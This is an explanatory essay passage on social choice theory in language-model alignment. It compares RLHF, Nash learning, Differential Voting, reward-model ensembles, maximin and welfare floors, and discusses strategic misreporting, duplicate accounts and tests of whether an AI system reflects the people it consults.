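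The language model then plays a game against versions of itself. Both players answer the same prompt, the preference model estimates which answer people would prefer, and training makes the answers that do well against the opponent more common. The opponent changes as training goes on. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player could do better by changing its answers alone:

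max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here π and π′ are the two players' ways of answering. Developers normally keep the penalty for drifting from the original model and apply it to both players, so the result depends partly on what the original model tended to write.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, without this penalty and with a finite set of possible answers, the solution is a maximal lottery. The result still holds when some people are indifferent, provided they choose at random. People may tend to pick whichever answer appears first, so the developer has to shuffle the order.

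The same paper tests the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, by asking it to name a favourite colour out of red, green and blue. The researchers invented three populations and drew 2,048 comparisons from each. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method from the Nash learning family.

| Invented population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
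| Three of five people rank blue first, and the other two rank it last | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Always one colour (green in that run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

Both methods behaved as the theory predicts, which doesn't always happen in real training. But each answer was a single word, and the researchers knew the exact preferences behind the data. The experiment doesn't show how well self-play works on long answers, where the preference model has to predict people's opinions of text that nobody has judged.

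The paper also calls maximal lotteries the only random voting rule that avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, citing a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt. This depends on how one extends Arrow's conditions to random choices. In the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, removing A raises B's chance from 1/2 to 1 and lowers C's to 0, although no voter's preference between B and C has changed. This problem did not arise in the colour experiment, because independence was tested on a population in which blue beats every other colour.

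### What comparisons leave out

Following majorities more faithfully doesn't necessarily make people better off. Suppose the 51 people who prefer C to B do so by only 0.1 on a common scale from 0 to 1, while the 49 who prefer B do so by 0.9. Choosing C over B gives C's supporters a total of 5.1 points more but B's supporters 44.1 points less, so the majority's choice produces much lower total welfare.

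If people always choose the answer they prefer, comparisons can't show how strongly they prefer it. If the numbers were swapped, so that C's supporters preferred C by 0.9 and B's supporters preferred B by 0.1, the result would still be 51 to 49. More comparisons of the same kind would only measure that split more precisely.

Real choices are less consistent, and the inconsistency carries some information. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

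P(person prefers x to y) = σ(η × (u(x) − u(y)))

Here u is the person's utility, between 0 and 1, and σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section. The number η describes how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. At η = 0 they choose at random. Someone choosing between the best possible answer (utility 1) and the worst (utility 0) picks the best 73 per cent of the time at η = 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time at η = 5.

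At η = 10, the 51 people who slightly prefer C would pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while the 49 who strongly prefer B would almost always pick B. B would win by about 63 to 37, which is also better for total welfare. Above about η = 39, even people with slight preferences choose consistently, so C wins again.

This helps only up to a point, because the curve flattens and a strong preference affects the data less than its size warrants. With η still at 10, suppose 32 people prefer B to C by 0.9 and 68 prefer C to B by 0.1. Their comparisons split almost exactly 50–50, as they would if all 100 people were indifferent. Yet B is 22 points better in total for the divided group and no better for the indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises for any curve that isn't a straight line, even with only two answers and unlimited data.

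### Distortion

No method can always find the best answer from such comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion, a concept from social choice theory, to measure how badly a method can do. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means people could end up with a fifth of the average utility that was achievable.

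If each person makes one comparison and the list of answers is long, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, this is about η/2. Nash learning achieves this bound, so its guarantee is the best possible. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, its distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most D(η)². In this analysis, the same results apply to direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model.

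| η | Chance of choosing the best possible answer over the worst | Nash learning: worst case | RLHF without the penalty: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get weaker as people become more consistent, because consistent choices contain less information about how much people care.

The proof for Nash learning starts from the fact that, at equilibrium, people prefer the trained model's answers to those of any permitted rival at least half the time. One of those rivals is the model with the highest welfare. The curve linking utility gaps to choices is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4, and its average slope from zero to the largest possible gap is σ(η) − ½. The trained model can be preferred half the time over a rival with higher welfare only because the curve bends. The ratio of the first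 slope to the second, D(η), limits how much higher the rival's welfare can be. The proof for RLHF has to use the same step twice, which is why its upper limit is a square.

The gap between the methods can become very large once the penalty applies. The following example, adapted from Gölz and colleagues, uses η = 10 and 10,000 people.

| Answer | Utility for 9,998 people | Utility for the other 2 |
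|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons were between Z and either X or Y. X and Y almost always lose, but the two people who love Y give it about 2.5 wins in 10,000 comparisons, compared with 2.2 for X, so the reward model scores Y above X. If the original model hardly ever writes Z, the penalty prevents training from making Z common. Training then mainly chooses between X and Y, and it favours Y even though X's average utility is about 500 times as high. Nash learning would instead use the direct comparison between X and Y, in which 73 per cent of choices favour X.

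This example needs an extreme mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the two match. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. Gölz and colleagues warn that it shows new and highly ranked systems more often than others. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit under some ways of choosing pairs, so the top-ranked chatbot could in principle be far less useful to the average user than another on the list.

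Distortion is a worst-case measure, so a method with a poor guarantee may still do well on ordinary populations. It also requires everyone's utilities to lie on one scale with a meaningful zero, which choices alone can't establish. A developer can't read η directly from the data either, because careful choices between similar answers look the same as careless choices between very different ones. The results are a good reason to prefer Nash learning when a developer has only anonymous comparisons, but they don't predict how much welfare a particular model loses.

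### What a second comparison makes possible

Developers can recover some of the missing information by asking each person for more than one comparison, if they keep each person's answers together. For example, repeating a question helps distinguish firm disagreement from indifference, as it did with the 60–40 split.

Asking people twice still can't reveal which side cares more. If 32 people strongly prefer B and 68 slightly prefer C, about 37 people would choose B twice and 36 would choose C twice, assuming their slips are independent. The difference between these two figures equals the margin in the original vote, whatever people's preferences. Asking a third time can help, since 33 people would choose B all three times and only 27 would choose C all three times. In practice, people remember their earlier answers, so repeating a question is a poor way to measure strength of preference.

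Comparisons of different pairs can reveal more about people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answers. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can have a similar effect. Recording how long they take to choose can too, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly.

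Once the developer knows the distribution, it can pursue aims other than the highest total utility. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer that is worth 2 to everyone and another that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, so the totals are equal. Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning despite the name, multiplies utilities instead of adding them. It favours the equal outcome, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. With only one comparison per person, no rule could reliably identify which answer was the equal one.

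Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't necessarily improve the existing rules. Borda and maximal lotteries use only the totals for each pair of answers, and Gölz and colleagues prove that their guarantees can't fall below D(η) however many comparisons each person makes. The same limit applies to any rule that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other by majority vote. In the proof, a few people love the answer that is best for total welfare, but it narrowly loses every contest, so a rule that reliably finds such answers must sometimes choose one that loses every majority vote.

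### Loss functions that imitate voting rules

Some developers may still want to follow majorities but keep a reward model, which is simpler to use than self-play. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) attempts this by changing the penalty that training minimises. It proposes one penalty for the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, and another for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons.

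For each comparison, the Copeland version is

penalty = −y × s(gap) + (λ/2) × gap²

The gap is the difference between the two answers' scores, and y is 1 if the person chose the first answer and −1 if they chose the second. The function s rises steeply around zero and then levels off, so a large lead for the chosen answer counts for little more than a small one. The last term stops the scores from growing without limit.

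An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of answers, the best fit puts the majority's choice ahead. They show that the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty does the same for a single pair, yet it produces the Borda count when there are several pairs. A second theorem recovers Copeland's count of wins and losses, but the model's own scores decide those contests, not people's votes. Neither result proves that the trained ranking follows the Copeland rule.

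Adding up the penalty over all pairs suggests that it often won't. If every pair comes up equally often, λ is tiny and s is very steep, the best fit is the ranking that agrees with the largest total of majority margins, which is the Kemeny rule. In the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, this rule gives the ranking B, C, A, whereas Copeland gives a three-way tie. If λ is large, the scores stay close together, s is almost a straight line, and the best fit follows the Borda count again. For the 100 people, C wins with the tiny λ and steep s, and B wins with the large λ.

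The paper's table of properties also contains a contradiction. It lists the Kemeny rule as always choosing a Condorcet winner but not always choosing an answer that a majority ranks first, although any such answer is a Condorcet winner. The general idea is still valuable because it lets developers choose the voting rule and discuss it openly. But a loss function may not implement the rule it is named after, so developers should test it on rankings with known winners.

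### Several reward models and personalised models

Every method described so far produces one policy for everybody. A developer can instead train several reward models, each representing a different outlook. The usual approach sorts people into groups, by demographics or by similar choices, and fits a model to each group. In a 2025 paper, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira look for a small set of weighted reward models whose combined choices reproduce the percentages in the data, without sorting people into groups. If 60 per cent of people prefer B to A, then models with 60 per cent of the total weight should score B higher.

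For the basic-income question, four models are enough to match all three percentages exactly:

| Ranking | Weight in the set of models | Actual share of the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0% | 15% |
| A, C, B | 40% | 25% |
| B, A, C | 8% | 8% |
| B, C, A | 41% | 26% |
| C, B, A | 11% | 26% |

The set preserves the split on every pair but not the groups of people who produced it. Only 11 per cent of its weight is on a model that ranks C first, although 26 per cent of the people rank C first. If the assistant picked a model at random for each conversation and gave the answer that model ranks first, it would give B 49 per cent of the time and C 11 per cent. Pairwise percentages don't determine how many people rank each answer first, so a developer who wants to match first choices has to ask people for them or keep each person's comparisons together.

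The developer also has to decide how to use the models. It could show the user several answers side by side, write one statement that combines them, let the user pick a model, or choose one at random. Showing several answers preserves the most disagreement but gives the user more to read. Choosing at random lets minority answers still appear sometimes but makes the answers less consistent.

Personalisation adapts the reward to each user. Few people make enough comparisons to train a separate model, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that share most of the model among users. One approach learns a few common reward functions and estimates how much weight each person gives them. For example, one function might reward taking a position, another balance and a third evidence. Dana ranks A first, C second and B third, which suggests that she cares most about a clear position, then evidence,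 then balance. The system could then predict that she would like an answer that takes a position and cites the pilot schemes, even though the developer never offered her one.

This could serve Dana better than any vote. But the estimate is based on very few choices, and the common functions may omit what matters to her. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. If Dana only gets answers that agree with her about basic income, she may never see the best arguments against her view. Personalisation also doesn't help with decisions that affect other people.

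### Protecting the worst-off

When everyone has to share a decision, a developer may want to make sure nobody does too badly. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an early method for this, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024 because they thought standard RLHF could follow a majority and ignore a minority. It aims to learn what different groups want and then train the model to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible.

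Suppose 80 people would get an average utility of 0.9 from one answer and 0.6 from another, while 20 people would get 0.1 and 0.5. The first answer has the higher total utility, 74 against 58. The maximin rule picks the second because its worst-off group gets 0.5, compared with 0.1 under the first.

The main objection is that this rule ignores both the size of the groups and the size of the other groups' losses. It would make the same choice if the minority were one person, or if the second answer improved that person's utility by only 0.01. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Merging the 20 people into the 80 would hide their loss, while dividing people more finely could let a very small group control the outcome. The rule also requires utilities to be comparable between groups, because otherwise "worst-off" has no clear meaning.

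### Optimising welfare consequences directly

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues propose a less drastic form of protection in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026). They start from how a model's decisions affect each person and work back to the model that would produce those effects. They assume that every decision is between two options and that each person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of that option's features.

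The paper defines a model's impact as an average over all decisions. Each decision contributes the difference in features between the two options, multiplied by the probability that the model picks the first option minus one half. Multiplying the impact by a person's weights, feature by feature, and adding up the results gives that person's gain or loss compared with a model that chooses by coin toss. Total welfare and each person's share of it are therefore linear functions of the impact. Finding the best impact becomes a standard optimisation problem, even with extra conditions, and the developer can convert the solution back into a model.

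One possible condition is a welfare floor for each person. Suppose an assistant serves ten people and decides equally often whether to take a position and whether to cite evidence. Taking a position gives nine of them 1 point each and takes 5 points from the tenth. Citing evidence gives everybody 1 point. The gains below are for one decision of each kind, compared with tossing a coin for both.

| | Takes a position | Cites evidence | Gain for each of the nine | Gain for the tenth | Total |
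|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always | Always | 1.0 | −2.0 | 7.0 |
| Nobody worse off than with coin tosses | 60% of the time | Always | 0.6 | 0 | 5.4 |

The floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Here the tenth person counts 1.8 times. At that weight, their objection exactly balances the nine people's interest in a clear position, so how often the assistant takes a position depends on the floor.

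Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider softer conditions. One allows a person to suffer a loss if average welfare rises enough as a result. Another limits how much everyone else can lose to accommodate one person. Unlike a floor, this second condition reduces that person's influence.

They tested the approach on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Both the model with the highest total welfare and the one that standard RLHF would produce left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without lowering everyone else's welfare.

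The test used the same decisions to estimate people's preferences and to measure their welfare, so it doesn't show that floors would hold for new prompts. The method also needs preferences to be linear in the chosen features (15 for the chatbot responses). A more basic problem is that fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did, gives careful annotators more influence than careless ones. A floor of zero avoids part of this problem, because rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change whether they are better or worse off than with coin tosses. But zero is a low standard, since hardly anyone would judge an assistant against one that answers at random.

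### The rules compared

The guarantees below hold under the assumptions that go with each method, such as enough data and training that reaches its target.

| Rule | Input needed | What it guarantees | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF (Borda count) | Pairwise comparisons | Ranks answers by their average wins, if scores are unrestricted | Can reject a Condorcet winner; near-copies and the choice of pairs affect the result |
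| Maximal lottery, through Nash learning | Pairwise comparisons, and a preference model for new answers | Chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one; best worst-case welfare from one comparison per person | Ignores strength of preference beyond what inconsistent choices reveal; a minority's favourite may never appear |
| Differential Voting losses | Pairwise comparisons | Follow the majority on a single pair | The ranking of several answers may follow a different rule from the one named |
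| Several reward models | Pairwise comparisons | Together reproduce the split of opinion on each pair | Can misstate how many people rank an answer first; someone must still decide which model to use |
| Personalised models | Several comparisons from each user, kept together | No general guarantee; can adapt to one person's tastes | Little data per person; may reinforce existing views; no use for shared decisions |
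| Maximin | Group membership and comparable utilities | The worst-off group does as well as possible | A tiny gain for one group can outweigh large losses for others |
| Welfare floors | Each person's utility as a weighted sum of known features | Nobody falls below the floor, if some model can meet it | Real preferences may not be linear; total welfare depends on how people's scales compare |

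## False reports and duplicate participants

The rules described so far treat every report as truthful and as coming from a different person. But someone who understands a rule can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, and someone with several accounts can have their preferences counted several times.

### Lying under the Borda count

If the 100 people report honestly, the Borda count picks B. The 26 people who rank C, B, A would rather have C. If some of them report C, A, B instead, each moves one point from B to A, while C's total stays the same.

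| People who misreport | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 109 | 103 | B |
| 7 | 95 | 102 | 103 | C |
| 14 | 102 | 95 | 103 | C |
| 26 | 114 | 83 | 103 | A |

The lie puts C ahead if between 7 and 14 people tell it. If all 26 tell it, A wins, which is the answer they like least. Each person has to lie about only one comparison, by claiming to prefer A to B, so 7 false comparisons out of 300 could change which answer a reward model scores highest.

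Their opponents, Eli and the others who rank B, C, A, can do the same by reporting B, A, C to lower C's score. If eight people on each side lie, A wins with 104 points to B's 101 and C's 95, although both groups actually rank A last.

Dana's group can lie more safely. If seven of the 25 people who rank A, C, B report C, A, B instead, C wins, and C still wins if all 25 do. They only need to know that A has no chance and that nobody else is lying.

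### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules among voting rules that accept every possible set of rankings, pick a single winner without using chance, and have at least three options that can win. In a dictatorship, one fixed person always gets their favourite of the options that can win.

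One proof builds a group ranking from any strategyproof rule, then applies Arrow's theorem. To rank A against B, the proof moves both to the top of everyone's ballot, keeps each person's order of the two, and ranks the winner above the other. Strategyproofness ensures that this ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so there must be a dictator.

Majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two options, and choosing the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, as with the 101 people who each had an ideal answer length. Someone who wants a shorter answer than the median can't lower the median by reporting an even shorter length, because the middle person stays the same.

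The theorem guarantees that one person could change the result by lying under some set of rankings, but it doesn't show that such manipulation is common or easy. None of the 100 people can change the Borda result alone, but one could if six others had already lied and left B and C tied.

Gibbard extended the result to random rules in 1977. A strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking or chooses between two fixed answers. If there are at least three answers and the rule must also pick any answer that everyone ranks first, it must draw a person at random and use their favourite. Dana has no reason to lie under this rule, because her ranking matters only if she is drawn, and then her favourite is chosen.

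However, using this random rule to encourage honest reports reduces total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated that, on their four datasets, the rule would lose 15.7 per cent of the best achievable total welfare for kidney allocation, 26.0 per cent for chatbot responses, 31.0 per cent for food donations and 41.8 per cent for trolley problems. The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided.

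### Strategic contributors to RLHF

An annotator can influence the result more than a voter can, because one person may supply many comparisons. Suppose the developer pools all 300 comparisons from the 100 people, and one person who ranks C first submits seven extra copies of "C over B". The reward model then scores C highest, even though that person reported their preferences honestly.

Limiting everyone to the same number of comparisons prevents this, but people can still exaggerate. If Dana would naturally pick A over C 73 per cent of the time, her choices are 23 points from an even split. Picking A every time moves them to 50 points, which more than doubles her influence on the pooled percentage. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model of RLHF, this kind of exaggeration always benefits the person who does it, whatever other people report.

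They also prove that RLHF becomes strategyproof once everyone chooses with perfect consistency, since nobody can then exaggerate further. This doesn't contradict the Borda example, which has three answers and a developer who uses only the top one. Their result concerns a system that chooses between two options at a time and reproduces the split in people's labels.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study contributors who care about the final model. Each contributor's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and each receives a fixed set of pairs of answers to compare. They may compare them using their real weights or invented ones.

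For example, one contributor cares only about evidence and another only about brevity.

| | Evidence | Brevity | Total if both are honest | Total if the first contributor lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Long answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both contributors are honest, the short answer wins. But the first contributor can pretend to dislike brevity as much as they like evidence, which cancels out their reported support for the short answer. The long answer then wins, and the first contributor's real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper shows that the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, the method meant to protect the worst-off group.

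In the worst case, one person can eliminate almost all the achievable welfare by falsely reporting a strong preference for a feature that nobody cares about. In the paper's example, though, everyone else's preferences are so weak that together they barely match the strongest preference one person is allowed to report.

Preventing lies can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k contributors, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, however much data it has. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them, or 99 in total. A strategyproof method that draws a person at random and uses their favourite gives a total of about 1. The losses of 16 to 42 per cent on real data suggest that such extreme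 cases are unusual.

### A median rule for reward models

To avoid this result, we have to restrict the problem, for example to single-peaked preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each contributor's weights separately and taking the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the model with the best worst-case performance across all the medians consistent with the data.

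Suppose five people's weights on taking a position are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both favour taking a position. If the first person reports −20, the average falls to −3, but the median is still 1.

The rule requires that the model can adjust each feature independently. The short and long answers don't meet this requirement, because the answer with more evidence is also less brief. This is why lying about brevity worked. Real answers often involve such trade-offs.

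Even when the assumption holds, the rule is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can make lying worthwhile. The limit on a liar's gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The welfare guarantee also has a term that grows with the number of contributors, and if that number doubled, each person would have to make four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same.

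A more serious problem is that the median, like majority rule, ignores how strongly people feel. If 51 people have a weight of 0.1 on some feature and 49 have a weight of −0.9, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.39. The paper's proof that the rule approaches the best result assumes that the median approaches the average as more people join, which is false for lopsided preferences like these. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how the rule performs with real annotators.

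### Careless answers

Most bad data probably doesn't come from people trying to steer the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several studies reporting that more than 20 per cent of the labels in many preference datasets are noise. If each of the 300 comparisons had an independent 20 per cent chance of being reversed, B's expected lead over A would shrink from 60–40 to 56–44, but the expected Borda order would stay the same. Unlike random carelessness, a strategic lie pushes the result in a chosen direction.

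Careless answers aren't always random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without having a real opinion, or make one up from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

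Removing suspicious answers can discard valid ones. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa et al. (2025) automatically identified apparent mislabels in Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and removing them improved the trained models. But that dataset mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a label that looks wrong by one standard may be right by the other. Screening applicants by their agreement with the developer, as Coyne says OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also gives them a reason to guess which answers the company wants.

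### Paying for effort and honesty

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people, offers ways to reward good reports. The simplest is output agreement, which pays annotators when their answers match someone else's. This can reward effort, but annotators could also earn the full payment if they all chose the first answer every time, without reading either one. Dana would have a reason to report the popular view instead of her own.

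Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to fix the second problem. Participants give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and those whose answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. If people predict that 30 per cent will rank A first and 40 per cent do, those who chose A earn the bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so Dana should expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

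In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a payment scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They hope to prove, but have not yet proved, that it rewards both effort and truthfulness and leaves no way to profit from uninformed agreement.

Developers can also check some of the work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) combines audits with bonuses for annotators who verify AI output. In its main model, effort is proportional to the audit rate times the bonus, so a developer who halves the audits has to double the bonus to maintain the same effort. The method still sustained effort when simulated annotators responded only 25 to 75 per cent as strongly as the model assumed, but real annotators may behave differently. An audit also needs a correct answer to check against, and there isn't one for Dana's preference about basic income.

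These payments work best when annotators don't much care how the model turns out. A campaigner who wants it to favour one party may give up a small bonus to influence it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes proposals based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges participants for the harm their reports do to others. In the evidence and brevity example, the liar gains 0.25 by switching the result to the long answer but would have to pay the 0.5 that the other contributor loses, so lying would leave the liar worse off. However, this requires measuring utilities in money and charging people for taking part, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings.

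### Duplicate identities

Duplicate participants can change a result, just as near-copies of answers can. C beats B by 51 to 49 among the 100 people. If Eli opens three extra accounts and reports B, C, A from each, B beats C by 52 to 51 and replaces C as the Condorcet winner. Under pairwise majority, Dana then gets her last choice instead of her second.

Fake accounts are more effective when they also report false preferences. Under the Borda count, someone whose true ranking is C, B, A needs seven extra accounts to make C win if all of them report that ranking. If the extra accounts report C, A, B instead, four are enough, and C beats B by 111 points to 109.

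Strategyproof rules don't prevent this, because they protect against false preferences only when the group of people is fixed. If the developer draws one ranking at random, Eli's three extra accounts raise B's chance from 34 to about 36 per cent. In the five-person example, if the person with a weight of −2 opens two more accounts, the median falls from 1 to −1 and the model stops taking positions.

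A rule could resist duplicates by ignoring how many people support each answer, but it would treat a 99–1 split the same as a 1–99 split. Any rule that depends on the number of supporters therefore needs a way to check who is entitled to take part and whether they have already done so.

### What a manipulator needs to know

A common objection is that successful manipulation requires information few participants have. The people who rank C first would have to know that B was narrowly ahead, that A was far enough behind, and how many others would lie. An ordinary annotator sees only some of the pairs and may not know which rule the developer uses. This is a good reason to doubt that isolated annotators often lie as people do in the Borda example.

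Organised groups such as companies or campaigns are better placed to use false reports, because they could survey people themselves, study published preference data and tell their members exactly what to report. They can also see the current standings on public leaderboards. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines a strategy that doesn't require false votes. Someone promoting a model finds the language in which it ranks highest against its rivals, then submits more prompts in that language. The experiments used data from LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, and added up to 10,000 copies of real votes, equal to about 10 per cent of the dataset.

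The objection is also much weaker for exaggeration and duplicate accounts. Dana can make her choices look more decisive without knowing anything about the other 99 people, and Eli doesn't need to predict the vote to see that three extra accounts could help B. Keeping the aggregation rule secret would make precise lies harder, but would also make it harder for honest participants to find out how the developer used their input.

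## Judging whether a result reflects the people consulted

A developer could choose a sensible rule, get honest reports from 100 different people, and still be told that the result doesn't reflect what those people said. This complaint can mean at least five different things. The table gives a test for each meaning, along with a case that fails that test but passes another. C′ is the clumsy paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below C.

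| Meaning | Test | A case that fails | What the same case passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | No majority prefers another option to the result | Drawing one person's ranking at random for each conversation | Proportional weight |
| Respect for unanimous views | The result is never an option that everyone ranks below another | Always giving C′ | Responsiveness |
| Proportional weight for groups | A group with 40 per cent of the people decides about 40 per cent of the outcomes | Always giving C | Agreement with the majority |
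| Responsiveness | More support never hurts an option | Instant runoff | Respect for unanimous views |
| Individual influence | The result would differ without this person | C beating B by 51 to 49 | Agreement with the majority |

Drawing one person's ranking at random for each conversation and giving their first choice produces A 40 per cent of the time, B 34 per cent and C 26 per cent, in proportion to the number of people who rank each answer first. But 74 per cent of conversations then get A or B, although most people prefer C to A and most prefer C to B. Always giving C satisfies those majorities, but the 40 people who rank A first never get A.

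An assistant that always gives C′ does so even when everyone prefers C. It still passes the responsiveness test, because extra support can't hurt an option that always wins. Reward models can also go against unanimous preferences, as the example with evidence and clarity showed.

Instant runoff fails the responsiveness test with the same 100 people. Under the original rankings, it eliminates C, which has 26 first choices, and B then beats A by 60 to 40. Suppose the 15 people who rank A, B, C move B to the top. B's first choices rise from 34 to 49, but A's fall from 40 to 25, so A is eliminated instead of C. A's remaining supporters all rank C second, so C beats B by 51 to 49, and B loses because 15 people ranked it higher. Instant runoff respects unanimous views, apart from ties, because an option that everyone ranks below another has no first choices while the other remains.

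### Why individual influence is too strict

Dana might say that her input counted only if the result would have been different without it. By that test, nobody's input counted in the contest between B and C. C still wins by 50 to 49 without one of its own supporters, and by 51 to 48 without one of B's. Yet the result depends entirely on the 100 people's votes, and B would have won if any three of C's supporters had stayed away.

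The test gives stranger results in closer contests. If 101 people split 51 to 50, removing anyone on the winning side produces a tie, so all 51 of them pass the test and the other 50 fail, even though everyone's input counted equally.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the developer considered anyone's preferences, either. Suppose a developer counts the ballots without reading them, then picks B if the number is even and C if it is odd. With 100 ballots the result is B, and removing any one of them changes it to C, so everyone has individual influence.

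A better measure is the chance that a person's vote will decide the result, calculated before anyone knows how the others will vote. If 100 other people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, the 101st person breaks a tie about 8 per cent of the time. With a million others, the chance is about 0.08 per cent. In each case the chance is small, but it is the same for every voter, which is a more reasonable requirement for a rule. Dana still can't tell from this whether the developer included her ballot.

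### Treating an AI system as a voting rule

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose applying tests like these to a finished AI system. Social choice theorists use the term "social choice function" for a rule that takes people's preferences and picks one option. The paper describes a deployed system in the same way:

Y = f(X, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

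Here X is the user's prompt, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the system's answer. The preferences can be ordinary sentences. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. Parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, while eight universities and colleges each want it to feature their own agenda. The company that runs the chatbot isn't one of the stakeholders, because it chooses f.

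For any one prompt, the possible answers are like candidates and the stakeholders are like voters, but some voting conditions work poorly in this setting. For example, a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity because it treats them all equally. Bachmann and colleagues therefore add a condition called participation: stating your preferences should never get you a worse answer than staying silent. (The paper's formula for this is backwards, but its explanation is clear.) Participation is much weaker than individual influence, because a system can satisfy it even if a person's input makes no difference.

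Even so, some voting rules violate it. Suppose 25 people rank A, B, C, another 30 rank B, C, A, and 35 rank C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates A, and B then beats C by 55 to 35. If ten more people vote and also rank A, B, C, A rises to 35 first choices, so B is eliminated instead and C beats A by 65 to 35. Those ten votes change the winner from B, the new voters' second choice, to C, their last.

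Nobody can prove that a large language model always satisfies such conditions, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often it breaks them. To test participation, a developer would run the system on many prompts, with and without each person's preferences, and record how often each person did at least as well by taking part. To test unanimity, the developer would look for answers that everyone prefers to the system's answer. There are too many answers to check them all, so the paper suggests checking only the one the system gives without stakeholder input. If everyone prefers that answer, consulting them made the result worse for all of them.

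Judging group proportionality requires a sequence of decisions. If a chatbot lists three universities in each answer, one answer is little evidence of whether it is fair to small institutions, but a thousand answers might show that it almost never lists them.

The paper reports no experiments, and a real test would be hard to run. The system would have to accept stakeholders' preferences, which many current systems don't. If 1,000 people's preferences fitted into the prompt, testing participation on 100 prompts, with ten runs of each, would take about a million answers. If the preferences entered through training instead, the developer would have to train 1,000 extra models, each without one person's preferences.

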